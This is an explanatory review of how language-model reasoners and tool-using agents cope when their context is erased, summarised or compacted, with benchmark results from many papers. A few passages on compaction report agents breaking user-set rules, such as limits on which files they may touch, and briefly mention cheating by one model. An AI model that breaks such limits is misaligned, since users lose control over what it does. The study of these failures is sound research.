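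The pieces can nest, just as functions in a program can call other functions. Suppose a computation takes T steps on an ordinary computer and needs S units of memory. Yang and colleagues prove that a fixed-size model with this erasing rule can carry it out by writing a number of tokens proportional to T, while keeping its context length at most proportional to S. Without erasing, the context has to grow with T.

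Solving a problem can take far more steps than the solver needs to remember at once. One test asks whether a logical formula is true when some variables must work for every value and others for at least one. A solver tries a variable as true, settles the rest of the formula, then tries it as false. With n variables there may be 2ⁿ combinations to explore, but the solver only needs to remember its current branch, which is n choices deep. For n = 10, erasing finished work cut the longest context from 151,661 tokens to 649. Models that erased finished work got every such formula right, while models that kept everything got 73%. With erasing, a 25-million-parameter network with a 2,048-token window solved 97% of the five-house version of Einstein's puzzle, in which the solver works out from clues who lives where and keeps which pet.

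Yang and colleagues made their training traces by running a solving algorithm that placed the markers. The network therefore learned what to erase by imitating a program that already had the right structure, and most real problems don't come with such a program.

A model can therefore lose its earlier text without harm if everything the rest of the work needs is short enough to fit in the carryover and the model writes it there before the reset. The question and the carryover together then satisfy the Markov condition, however long the deleted trace was. A large crossword may have too much state to fit. Even when the state is small, the model may leave it implicit or mention it too early for it to be included in the carryover.

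Some models also work better when they keep such a state up to date. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to track a coin through a series of flips, where the entire state is heads or tails. One model updated a small fixed-size state as it read, and another wrote out its reasoning afterwards in the usual way. After training on at most 10 flips, the first model scored 98% on sequences of up to 100 flips, and the second scored 12%. The first model had evidently learned a rule for updating the state that worked at any length tested, but this was not a test of resets, because the model could still look back at the earlier text.

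### Carrying a summary

Delethink relies on the model happening to write what matters near the end of a chunk. *InftyThink* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead has the model reason for a stretch, summarise its progress and restart with only the question and the latest summary. The model repeats this until it writes an answer in place of a summary.

To teach the format, they cut existing reasoning traces into pieces of up to 4K tokens and had a larger model summarise the work so far at each cut. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 44.0% on the 2024 AIME when trained on these pieces, compared with 32.9% when trained on the uncut traces. Its score on GPQA-Diamond rose from 43.9% to 53.0%. Cutting at 2K or 6K tokens gave smaller gains over the uncut traces on the AIME.

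These gains are probably due in part to a weak baseline. Many base models first train on texts of only 4K or 8K tokens, and nearly half the uncut traces were longer than 4K, so the full-trace version had to reason at lengths where such models tend to be unreliable. Larger models gained less. Across all the questions in three benchmarks, a 14B model went from 82.1% to 82.2% and a 32B model from 85.7% to 86.9%.

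Summaries mostly lower the scores of models that have not been trained to use them. Yan and colleagues interrupted a 1.5B R1-Distill model every 4K tokens and restarted it from a summary. Its score on GPQA-Diamond fell from 34.7% to 26.8% with its own summaries, and to 31.9% with summaries from a 70B model. AIME scores rose slightly with two of the three summarisers, but that exam has only 30 problems. Delethink caused no such drop in untrained models of the same family. One likely reason is that the last few thousand tokens of a trace look like ordinary reasoning, which the model can continue, while it has not learned to continue from a summary.

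The follow-up paper, *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), used reinforcement learning to reward a 1.5B model for reaching the right answer at the end of the whole chain. This also rewarded early summaries that helped the model later. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 29.5% to 50.9%, while the same kind of training on a model that kept its full reasoning trace raised the score from 26.7% to 38.8%.

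The summarising model wrote more tokens, averaging 23K compared with 18K, which could explain part of its lead. But a version that was also rewarded for finishing in fewer rounds averaged 13K tokens and still scored 44.0%. Because its contexts were shorter, the summarising model that wrote 23K tokens also took less time per problem, 103 seconds compared with 175 for the full-trace model.

Yan, Jiang and colleagues then swapped in summaries written by another model. This raised the AIME score from 29.5% to 32.4% before reinforcement learning, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.4% afterwards. Forcing the trained model to summarise after a fixed 5K tokens, rather than at points it selected, lowered the score by about as much. The differences amount to less than one problem on a 30-problem exam, though after training the effects were in the same direction on the 2025 AIME and a third contest. The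 results suggest that the best carryover depends on which model will read it, so a summary that looks clear to a person or a stronger model may not be the most useful.

The model trained to summarise also scored higher than Delethink's published results on both AIME exams, with the same base model and training problems. However, it had an extra stage of training on worked examples, and the Delethink curves came from the earlier paper instead of a new run. We therefore cannot tell from this comparison whether summaries carry more useful information than the last few thousand tokens.

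### A million steps with a reset after each one

The shortest possible chunk is a single step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that makes a new model call for every move in the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. The leading reasoning models of 2025 were reliable only up to five or six disks when they had to write out the whole solution.

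Each call in MAKER receives a short description of the current position, and returns one move and the position that results. Resets alone would not be enough. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of getting through even 100 steps without a mistake is 37%, and the chance of getting through a million is practically zero. MAKER therefore asks the same question repeatedly and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability p, and all the wrong calls agree on one alternative (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

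1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99, the system would finish all 1,048,575 moves without error about 34% of the time at k = 3 and about 99% of the time at k = 4, because the extra vote of margin makes an error at each step about 99 times less likely. MAKER also discards replies with formatting faults, on the assumption that they probably contain other mistakes. It completed the 20-disk puzzle without error, and relatively small models without special reasoning training were good enough.

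Several features of the puzzle made this possible. The position of the disks fits in a few lines, and each call can work from it without the earlier moves. The researchers defined in advance what counts as a step. Software can check exactly whether two votes are for the same move. At every step, the right answer was more likely than any single wrong one. A proof or an essay lacks most of these features. Its steps have no fixed size, two good continuations may share no words, and nobody knows beforehand which earlier facts a later step will need.

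### Errors that spread and errors that stay

Resets may also help by removing mistakes. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) cites Sinha and co-authors (2025), who attribute the decline of models on long puzzles to self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes, still in its context, make later mistakes more likely. If so, models fail some long tasks because their context retains too much of their earlier work.

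Pushkin and Abbé studied how the same effect can help. They gave models the rules and the best strategy for Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n pieces swap places by sliding and jumping, and asked for eight moves at a time. When GPT-5.2 got the first move right, it stayed accurate across the remaining seven. The effect was weaker in o4-mini, an older OpenAI model. This is a correlation, and a correct first move may partly reflect an easy stretch of the puzzle. But if correct text does make later text more likely to be correct, a reset removes that benefit as well as the harm from earlier errors.

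Single-step resets also make it harder to recover from mistakes. A model that can see its trace may notice a mistake and go back, but if a call receives only the current position, its input contains nothing to show that the position is wrong, and every later call builds on the error. Voting is supposed to prevent this, but it works only if the right answer is the most common one. If each call is right with probability p = 0.4, a three-vote margin picks the right answer 23% of the time, and larger margins lower that rate.

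Checkers Jumping has such steps. There, o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few. In the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, its error rate never exceeded 8% on any step. The table shows how often the two models solved the whole puzzle at low reasoning effort.

| Model and puzzle | Moves needed | One move per call | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
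| o4-mini, n = 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, n = 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini, n = 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, n = 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, n = 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 failed every time on a 255-move puzzle but nearly always solved a 288-move one, so length was not the obstacle. Different models also failed on largely different moves, so the difficulty depends mostly on the model, and a mixture of models might overcome it.

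The last column shows LEAD, a method that restores a little context where it is needed. LEAD first collects several independent votes on the next move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they disagree, it has the model predict eight moves ahead, starting both from the current position and from the one before. It discards predictions that contradict the move already made, then counts the votes for the move in question. Looking ahead can show the model that a bad move leads nowhere, and starting one position earlier lets it reach the hard move from an easier one. Going back one position further did not significantly improve results.

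## Dropping the history of an agent's run

A model solving a puzzle can rebuild almost anything it loses by starting again from the question, but an agent that uses tools often can't, because much of its history is text it didn't write, such as search results, error messages and a customer's replies. A harness can also delete one kind of text from this history and keep the rest.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese AI company MiniMax, writes an agent's run as a repeating sequence:

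reasoning₁, action₁, observation₁, reasoning₂, action₂, observation₂, …

The reasoning is the trace the model writes before it acts. The action is a tool call or a message, such as a command to run a test, and the observation is whatever comes back. If the harness keeps everything, the history grows at each step t by this rule:

history(t+1) = history(t) + reasoning(t) + action(t) + observation(t)

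If it drops the traces, the rule becomes

history(t+1) = history(t) + action(t) + observation(t)

and the model can see what it did and what happened, but not why it did it. A harness can also drop old observations and keep the rest, or drop everything except the last few messages. These removals have different costs. A trace contains the model's own inferences, which it can in principle repeat from the remaining record. An observation may contain a fact that the agent can recover only by calling the tool again.

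### Removing the reasoning

Many harnesses drop traces without anyone deciding that they should. MiniMax (2025) noticed this a week after releasing its M2 model. OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions interface had no way to send earlier reasoning back to the model, and many applications left it out even where their interface allowed it. To persuade developers to fix this, MiniMax published M2's scores with and without earlier traces. The last column of the table shows the normalised gain calculated from these scores.

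| Benchmark | Task | Traces kept | Traces dropped | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Serve a simulated customer under a company's rules | 87 | 64 | 23 | 64% |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 | 18% |
| GAIA | Answer questions that need several tools | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 | 24% |
| xBench | Answer questions by deep search | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 | 18% |
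| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real bugs in code | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 | 7% |

MiniMax gave no run counts or error bars. The difference on SWE-bench Verified amounts to 11 of its 500 problems, and a repeat run could plausibly shift the score by that much. Chance is unlikely to explain the 23-point difference on τ²-Bench. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* also reports a small gain on code, an improvement of about 3% on SWE-bench from passing reasoning back. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes the gains as particularly large in deep search and software engineering, but it gives no figures, and the published SWE-bench scores don't support the claim about software engineering.

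Code repair probably loses so little because the agent turns its conclusions into edits. If it loses the trace in which it worked out that a function mishandles empty lists, the corrected function and the passing test remain. A customer-service agent may spend several turns establishing that a booking is refundable because of one clause in the company's policy and one detail in the customer's record. The clause and the detail remain in its history, but the conclusion was only in the trace, so the agent has to work it out again at each later turn and may reach a different answer. A wrongly issued refund can also fail the whole task, whereas a coding agent can respond to a failed test with another edit. A web-search agent's judgements about which leads were worthless may also exist only in its traces. MiniMax did not test any of these explanations.

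MiniMax fine-tuned M2 on runs in which reasoning, actions and observations alternate, so part of the 23-point loss may come from unfamiliar input rather than from the missing reasoning itself. Training a version of M2 without its earlier traces could separate the two causes, but MiniMax reported no such version. *DeepTool* (2026), which also trained a model to think between tool calls, found that keeping the earlier thinking raised scores on all seven of its benchmarks.

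### Agents that do not need their old traces

Some agents do as well or better without their old reasoning. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) deleted all earlier reasoning from runs on 80 coding, office, security and web tasks. The average score rose by 9 points to 71.8, and the agent read 63% less input. Scores rose by 23 points on one group of 20 tasks but by only 0.1 on another.

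In the same experiments, deleting pieces of reasoning at random also changed the scores, which is a reason to distrust any single comparison of this kind. A small change in the history can lead the agent to make a different tool call, which returns a different observation, and the two runs then diverge.

How much a trace matters depends partly on what the agent writes outside it. Many agents put a short note beside each action, and harnesses usually keep these notes when they delete the traces. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) took 400 decision points from saved runs and had two small Qwen models continue from each. When the models had to act without fresh reasoning, removing the old traces but keeping the notes changed the results by only about a quarter of a percentage point, up for one model and down for the other, so the notes evidently held what the models needed.

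Removing the notes as well left only the commands from the model's earlier replies. Qwen3-8B, now allowed to reason afresh, used up its 6,000-token limit in 112 of the 400 cases, compared with 5 when it had the complete history. Most of the traces that reached the limit ended with the model repeating the same passage.

Results from older models fit the difference between code and other tasks. In *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts*, Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg (2026) removed the reasoning from the tool-call history of a simple agent running on GPT-4-Turbo. Its success rate fell from 76.9% to 74.4% on reasoning tasks and rose from 52.2% to 54.4% on code. Changes of this kind hardly affected stronger models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers explain by the benchmark's short, simple tasks. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (2026) attributes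 the difference to the model itself. That would fit M2, which may need its traces because it learned to work with them.

Keeping old reasoning may hurt performance in plain conversation. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) let Qwen3.8-Flash keep its reasoning from earlier turns in four kinds of dialogue. Average results got worse in social role-play, emotional support and persuading people to donate, but improved in bargaining, where the model's margin rose from 0.51 to 0.57.

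DeepSeek's V3.2 model kept its reasoning traces while it was calling tools but discarded them whenever the user sent a new message. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the next version keeps all of its reasoning across user messages if the conversation involves tools, and still discards it in ordinary chat. Peleg Pelc and colleagues quote the company as saying it made the change because V3.2 had to reconstruct its problem-solving state from scratch after each new message. V4 can read a million tokens at once, which makes it practical to keep the longer history.

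Some harnesses can still accidentally keep this design from working by returning tool results to the model as if they were user messages. V4 may then treat an agent's run as ordinary chat and lose the traces. Similarly, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* warns developers that editing earlier parts of a conversation makes the interface drop the model's reasoning, after which answers can get worse and the model may use tokens repeating its earlier work.

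### Removing plans and observations

An agent often writes a plan near the start of a task. When the harness has to shorten the history, the plan seems like the obvious thing to save, because it is brief and the agent is supposed to follow it throughout.

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, tested this idea in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of a house in which an agent has to find, heat, clean and move objects. They first measured how much the plan affects the model's internal computation. They asked a Llama 3.1 model for a plan, let it carry on, and then replayed the same actions and observations with the plan and the request for it left out. Before each action they compared the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers inside the network from which it produces its next word:

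contrast = 1 − cos(hidden state with the plan, hidden state without it)

A contrast of 0 means the two hidden states point in the same direction. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the average contrast fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second. For an 8-billion-parameter version, it fell from 0.382 to 0.068.

This does not show that the model had forgotten the plan, because the two histories also differ in length, and the model's later thoughts, which appear in both, can repeat parts of the plan. The pattern also did not hold in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, where the contrast grew over the run to about 0.13.

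Mehta and Datta then actually shortened the history. They ran the larger Llama model five times on each of 30 tasks under four policies.

| What the agent could see | Successes in 150 runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 85 | 56.7% |
| System prompt and last four messages ("naive eviction") | 33 | 22.0% |
| The same, with the plan pinned | 31 | 20.7% |
| The same, with about six reminders per run | 37 | 24.7% |

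Naive eviction cut the agent's successes by more than half, and pinning the plan recovered none of the loss. The differences among the three shortened versions are small enough to be noise. A plan lists what the agent intends to do but leaves out what it has found, so an agent looking for a mug with only four messages in view can't tell which cupboards it has already searched. Mehta and Datta recommend keeping a broader record that includes the goal, the constraints, important tool results and unfinished subgoals.

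They also give several caveats about these figures. Only the totals survive, not the results for each task, so they could not calculate error bars that account for repeated runs on the same task. The four policies gave the model different amounts of text. Eviction removed actions, observations and reasoning along with the plan, so it is unclear how much of the 35-point gap came from each. The model dates from 2024, and newer models may cope better.

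Coding agents seem able to work with far fewer of their old observations. In 2025, researchers at JetBrains tested observation masking, in which the harness replaces any tool output older than a set number of turns with a short placeholder. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, report that on SWE-bench Verified this matched the solve rate of summarising the history, at lower cost. Because the comparison is between two ways of shortening the history, it doesn't show how much is lost relative to keeping everything.

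Masking is also much less disruptive than naive eviction because the agent keeps the original request and a record of its own actions. The removed text is often an old version of a file the agent has since edited, and it can open the current version when needed. In web search, clearing old results can even raise the score, as the next section describes.

### Why standard benchmarks show so little loss

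Salle and colleagues set out to measure what compaction costs the best agents on long tasks. They fixed the harness, an open-source one called OpenCode, and changed only when and how it compacted. They used three benchmarks:

- PaperBench, in which an agent writes the code to reproduce a machine-learning paper from scratch (3 papers)
- ProgramBench, in which it rebuilds a program that it can run but whose source code it can't see (2 programs)
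- PostTrainBench, in which it has ten hours to train a small language model for a particular test (6 combinations of model and test)

By default, the agent writes the summary itself when the context reaches a set length. The researchers varied this threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times. At the highest, both averaged two compactions or fewer.

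Dropping more of the history made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, did worse on PaperBench at the lowest threshold, scoring 0.38 compared with about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. Its ProgramBench score stayed roughly flat. Results on PostTrainBench varied too much to support a conclusion.

They also compared methods of compaction at the lowest threshold. The table shows what happened on PaperBench.

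| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent summarises its own work (default) | baseline | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Default, and clear old tool outputs | little change | little change | little change |
| Default, and save the full history to a file | little change | little change | 0.24 |
| Remove older reasoning, then summarise | no loss | 0.43 | no loss |
| A smaller model writes the summary | little change | 0.43 | 0.18 |

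No method beat the default. Saving the full history to a file makes compaction lossless in principle, since the agent can look up anything the summary left out, but it did not help and may have hurt the weakest model. Removing old reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's score by a quarter but did not lower the other two models' scores, which again suggests that the effect depends on the model. These figures are rough because they come from three papers with two runs of each. They also exclude runs without a valid submission, although no method failed consistently more often than the others.

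Salle and colleagues argue that forgetting does little harm on these benchmarks because of how they are designed. The task is fixed at the start, no user changes it along the way, and the agent's work stays on disk. After a compaction, the agent can reread its own files and recover most of what the summary lost. A flat score is therefore to be expected, and it doesn't show that strong agents hardly need their history. Agents that hand a project over from one session to the next rely on the same kind of record.

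Results can be very different on tasks without such a record. Salle and colleagues cite an experiment in which a GPT-5 agent using compaction scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark where a few documents are enough to answer each question. The agent scored 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on nearly every line of a long input. A summary can hold the few facts needed for BrowseComp-Plus, but not the thousands of lines needed for OOLONG-Pairs.

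Benchmark scores can also miss a loss because they measure the finished product. ProgramBench gives the agent three rules at the start: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. After the first compaction, the rules exist only in the summary. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Later summaries build on earlier ones, so a rule that drops out rarely returns. Although the summary instructions explicitly called for constraints that should persist, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

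The researchers found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions between people and agents. An AI judge identified 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, and 81% survived in the summary. Descriptions of what to build were missing only 6% of the time. Instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, were missing 36% of the time, and limits on what the agent could touch were missing 37% of the time. The agent can see what the user wanted from a half-built feature in the code, but the code holds no trace of an instruction to leave a file alone.

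It is less clear whether agents then break the missing rules. On ProgramBench, an agent broke a rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases where the summary had dropped it and 0.3% where the summary had kept it. In the real sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 dropped rules that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 kept rules that did (19%). Agents broke dropped rules more often in both settings, but chance could easily explain either difference. Most of the cheating by Claude Opus 4.6 began before the first compaction, so a lost rule can't have caused it.

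### Information that no longer guides action

The agents in those coding sessions violated 19% of the relevant constraints that their summaries had preserved. Keeping information in the context does not ensure that the agent acts on it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues call this problem behavioural state decay in *Remember When It Matters* (2026). For example, an agent may note a requirement and break it an hour later while fixing an unrelated bug, or see a command fail and then try nearly the same one again.

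Their remedy is a second model, the memory agent, which runs beside the agent doing the work. At every step it does the following:

1. It reads the task description, the last eight messages and its own store of notes.
2. It updates the notes, which cover stable facts (requirements, file paths, verified details about a user) and past attempts with their results. It also keeps a private account of progress that the working agent never sees.
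3. It decides whether any of this is likely to matter for the next action. If so, it adds a short reminder to the working agent's next call. Otherwise it stays silent.

In one airline task, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but the company's records listed them as an ordinary member. Working alone, the agent believed the customer and paid compensation. With the memory agent running, the agent received a reminder to rely on the verified record. Both versions received the same information from the tool.

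Wu and colleagues tested the method on τ²-Bench and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent. When the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed the tasks, its success rate rose from 37.6% to 45.9% on Terminal-Bench and from 55.0% to 61.8% on τ²-Bench. When Opus 4.6 also performed the tasks, the gains were smaller: from 43.5% to 45.9% on Terminal-Bench, or two more of the 85 tasks, and from 66.2% to 68.7% on τ²-Bench.

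Part of Sonnet's gain may come from having a stronger model review its work, whether or not that model has memory. Wu and colleagues ran variants of the system on τ²-Bench that help to separate the effect of review from the effect of memory. The table gives the average success rate over all 278 tasks, and the average with the airline, retail and telecom parts weighted equally.

| Version (Sonnet 4.5 does the work) | All tasks | Equal weight per part |
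|---|---|---|
| No memory agent | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| All notes shown at every step | 58.6% | 61.5% |
| Reminders from a model that keeps no notes | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| Mem0, a general-purpose memory store with search | 60.8% | 62.1% |
| A reminder at every step | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| Full system | 61.2% | 64.3% |

Showing the agent every note helped less than choosing one for it, which supports the idea that visible information can go unused. But the system did almost as well without any notes, succeeding in one fewer of the 278 conversations. Most of the improvement therefore came from a second model reading the last eight messages and commenting on them, which requires no long-term store. Removing the notes lowered success on the airline tasks from 78% to 62%, below the level of the agent working alone, but raised it on the telecom tasks from 57.9% to 66.7%. Wu and colleagues ran each conversation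 once, so some of these changes are probably noise.

A memory agent that does its job poorly can also lower scores. When Wu and colleagues paired a larger Qwen model with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen memory agent that had not been trained for the role, the average score on a set of terminal tasks fell from 0.709 to 0.693. After the memory agent was trained on examples from the Opus version and then on the results of its own reminders, the score rose to 0.734. On Terminal-Bench, which was not used in training, the trained agent raised the larger model's success rate from 37.6% to 41.1%, or three more tasks out of 85.

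## Web search, where clearing the context can raise the score

Several developers have raised their scores on BrowseComp by deleting an agent's whole history, including its search results, partway through a search. This is surprising because MiniMax's M2 did worse on the same benchmark without its earlier reasoning traces. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. A question usually gives several vague clues about a person, event or thing, and the agent has to search until it finds something that fits them all.

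### How discard-all works

DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how discard-all works in a search:

1. The agent searches and reads pages, and the harness keeps every tool call and result.
2. When the history fills more than 80% of the context window (about 102,000 of 128,000 tokens), the harness deletes all the earlier tool calls and results.
3. The agent starts again from the original question, with whatever remains of its budget of steps.
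4. The cycle repeats until the agent answers or the budget runs out.

DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 51.4 on BrowseComp without this procedure, 60.2 when it summarised its history and continued, and 67.6 with discard-all. *QuarkMedSearch* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applied discard-all to a much smaller search agent trained for Chinese medical questions. The agent's score rose from 47.03 to 57.61 on BrowseComp and from 57.55 to 67.13 on the Chinese version of the test.

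A reset could help by making room for more steps, freeing the agent from a bad early plan, and reducing context rot, the decline in a model's performance as its context grows. Every reset does all three at once, so their effects are hard to separate.

### Room for more steps

Without resets, an agent has to stop when its context window is full. DeepSeek found that more than 20% of test cases overflowed V3.2's window. Lin and colleagues' agent finished only 63.5% of the English questions and 72.5% of the Chinese ones within its window and its limit of 128 tool calls. An agent that runs out of context is a weak baseline, since almost any method that let it continue would probably raise its score.

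*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), another model's technical report, treats discard-all mainly as a way to use more computation and compares it to pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. On 200 BrowseComp questions, the model reached 66.0% with discard-all and took 302 steps. Across the strategies tested, accuracy rose with the number of steps.

Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSwing*, split an agent's score into two parts:

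score = chance of finishing × chance that a finished answer is right

With resets, each attempt has less room and is less likely to finish, but the agent gets several attempts. If each attempt finishes with probability q, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of finishing within N attempts = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

In an invented example, an agent that keeps its full history finishes 80% of the time and is right in half of those cases, so it scores 40%. With resets, each attempt finishes 30% of the time, but 65% of finished answers are right. The score with resets is then 20% after one attempt, 33% after two, 43% after three and 54% after five. Resets therefore lower the score if the budget is small and raise it if the budget is large. Feng and colleagues found this pattern on BrowseComp. With few turns allowed, some strategies for shortening the history did worse than keeping it all. With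 400 turns, every strategy did better, and discard-all raised the score of GPT-OSS-120B from 39.5 to 50.5.

A fairer test gives each approach the same budget. DeepSeek compared its strategies at several levels of computation and included a baseline that ran separate searches in parallel and took the answer from the one with the fewest steps. Discard-all was about as accurate as this baseline and used far fewer steps. In *When History Is Multimodal*, Su, Pang and colleagues (2026) used the same Gemini model, tools and stopping rule throughout. On 200 BrowseComp questions, discard-all raised accuracy from 59.8% to 71.3%, while the average number of uncached tokens per question fell from 1.03 million to 0.79 million. The agent may still have taken more steps, because each step uses fewer tokens when the context is short.

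In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead matched the number of tool calls when they compared agents that managed their context with groups of ordinary agents that searched separately and voted on the answer. The best context-management method did better than the groups on BrowseComp and on BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed collection of documents. On xbench-DeepSearch, the groups did as well or better.

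### Escaping a bad plan

Lin and colleagues suspect that an agent often overflows its context because it adopted a poor search plan and kept making unproductive calls until the window was full. Clearing the history would give it a chance to choose another plan. Clearing also frees room in the context, and they did not test the two effects separately.

Xia and colleagues provide more direct evidence. When a model gave up or gave a wrong answer with low confidence, they prompted it to keep searching, up to twice per question, with its history still in the context. On BrowseComp, the share of runs that ended in one of these two ways fell only from 58.2% to 57.8% for GLM-4.7 and from 53.4% to 53.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. Prompting a model to continue was evidently not enough while its failed searches remained in the context.

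Resets also help outside web search. *AgentDiscover* (2026) describes a system that proposes candidate solutions and scores them. After more than five candidates in a row without improvement, resetting the context raised both the chance of beating the best score and the size of the improvement. The system stores its candidates in a database, so a reset cleared the agent's context without deleting the best solution so far.

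A summary can carry a bad plan across a reset. In one search described by Feng and colleagues, V3.2 was trying to identify a rapper. By turn 23, its history contained three wrong candidates and one promising new clue. The summary preserved the leading wrong candidate, and discard-all sent the agent back to a broad search. Keeping only the last five turns worked best because they included the new clue and left out most of the earlier distractions. This is a single case, but it shows why no fixed rule is best for every search.

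### Context rot

In the experiments by Xia and colleagues, the models had context windows of about 200,000 tokens or more and could take up to 100 turns. On 100 BrowseComp questions, repeated five times, neither GLM-4.7 nor Qwen3.5-397B ever ran out of either in the baseline, which kept the full history. They stopped early, after an average of 28 and 22 tool calls respectively. GLM-4.7 gave up in 38.6% of runs and gave a wrong answer while expressing doubt about it in another 19.6%. For Qwen3.5, the figures were 19.8% and 33.6%.

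The table shows the percentage of Qwen3.5's runs that ended in each outcome under different strategies. The column for confident wrong answers is 100 minus the sum of the other outcomes.

| Strategy | Correct | Gave up, or wrong and unsure | Wrong and confident | No answer | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 35.0 | 53.4 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 21.7 |
| Discard-all | 44.6 | 19.4 | 19.0 | 17.0 | 40.8 |
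| Keep only the latest results | 43.8 | 33.8 | 18.2 | 4.2 | 40.5 |
| Keep the latest results and summarise | 48.2 | 16.2 | 18.0 | 17.6 | 46.8 |
| Summarise at 32,000 tokens | 46.6 | 2.4 | 13.0 | 38.0 | 57.7 |
| Give subtasks to sub-agents | 54.0 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 30.4 | 57.4 |

Some runs end with the model giving up or giving a wrong answer it is unsure of. Discard-all reduced the share of these runs by 34 percentage points, but correct answers rose by fewer than 10 points. Runs that reached the turn limit without an answer rose by 17 points, and confident wrong answers rose by about 7. GLM-4.7 gained more, rising from 33.8% to 46.0% correct, while its share of runs that ended in giving up or an unsure wrong answer fell from 58.2% to 33.6%. A confident wrong answer may be worse for a user than an admission of failure, but both count the same in a score based only on correct answers.

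The discard-all in this experiment was also milder than DeepSeek's. At 32,000 tokens, it deleted all tool results except the latest. Waiting until 64,000 tokens doubled the share of runs that ended in giving up or an unsure wrong answer, to 41.2%. But accuracy fell by only 2.8 points, which is within the variation between repeated runs.

Both the length of the history and its content seem to contribute to the problem. Xia and colleagues had another model label each step by whether the agent was struggling, meaning that its attempts kept failing or it was making no progress. Runs ended more often in giving up or an unsure wrong answer when there was more struggling in histories of similar length, and when histories were longer but had similar amounts of struggling. A history full of failed searches may make the model more likely to predict another failure, much as earlier errors in a long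 puzzle can lead to later ones. Harder questions would also produce longer histories and more struggling, so these correlations cannot prove that the text itself is the cause. But the same early endings were common among failed runs on questions that the model usually got right, so difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Feng and colleagues tested length more directly by changing how much context GPT-OSS-120B and Tongyi-DR-30B could accumulate before each reset, while keeping the limit of 400 turns. On questions that a model finished under every setting, its answers became less accurate as the allowed context grew. A smaller allowance also means more restarts, so the test doesn't completely separate the effect of context rot from the benefit of a new plan.

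Accuracy among finished answers can also overstate the benefit of discard-all. On 73 difficult questions, V3.2 finished 40 with discard-all and got 24 right (60%). With summaries, it finished 72 and got 22 right (31%). Discard-all produced only two more correct answers, but it looks twice as accurate, largely because the agent ran out of turns under discard-all on many questions that it answered wrongly with summaries.

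### When findings have to accumulate

BrowseComp suits restarts unusually well. An agent needs only one successful line of search, and when it finds the right answer, it can check it against the clues. Clearing the history only means the agent has to find the useful facts again, and many of the deleted results were useless.

In *LoHoSearch*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark where restarting helps less. They used a graph of more than 7 million Wikipedia entries to write 544 questions in which each clue fits many candidates and only the combination identifies the answer. One question asks for a performer who toured with an unnamed band, appeared at a recurring event where the band also performed, and recorded a comedy album at another event that later made the band a guest of honour. The agent can't solve these clues one at a time, because the identity of each unnamed person,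 band or event depends on the others.

The table gives DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores on both benchmarks. Before the agent commits to an answer, the verifier does an extra check that the answer meets every condition in the question.

| Strategy | BrowseComp | LoHoSearch |
|---|---|---|
| No context management | 58.84 | 10.02 |
| Summary | 63.90 | 11.31 |
| Discard-all | 67.10 | 12.41 |
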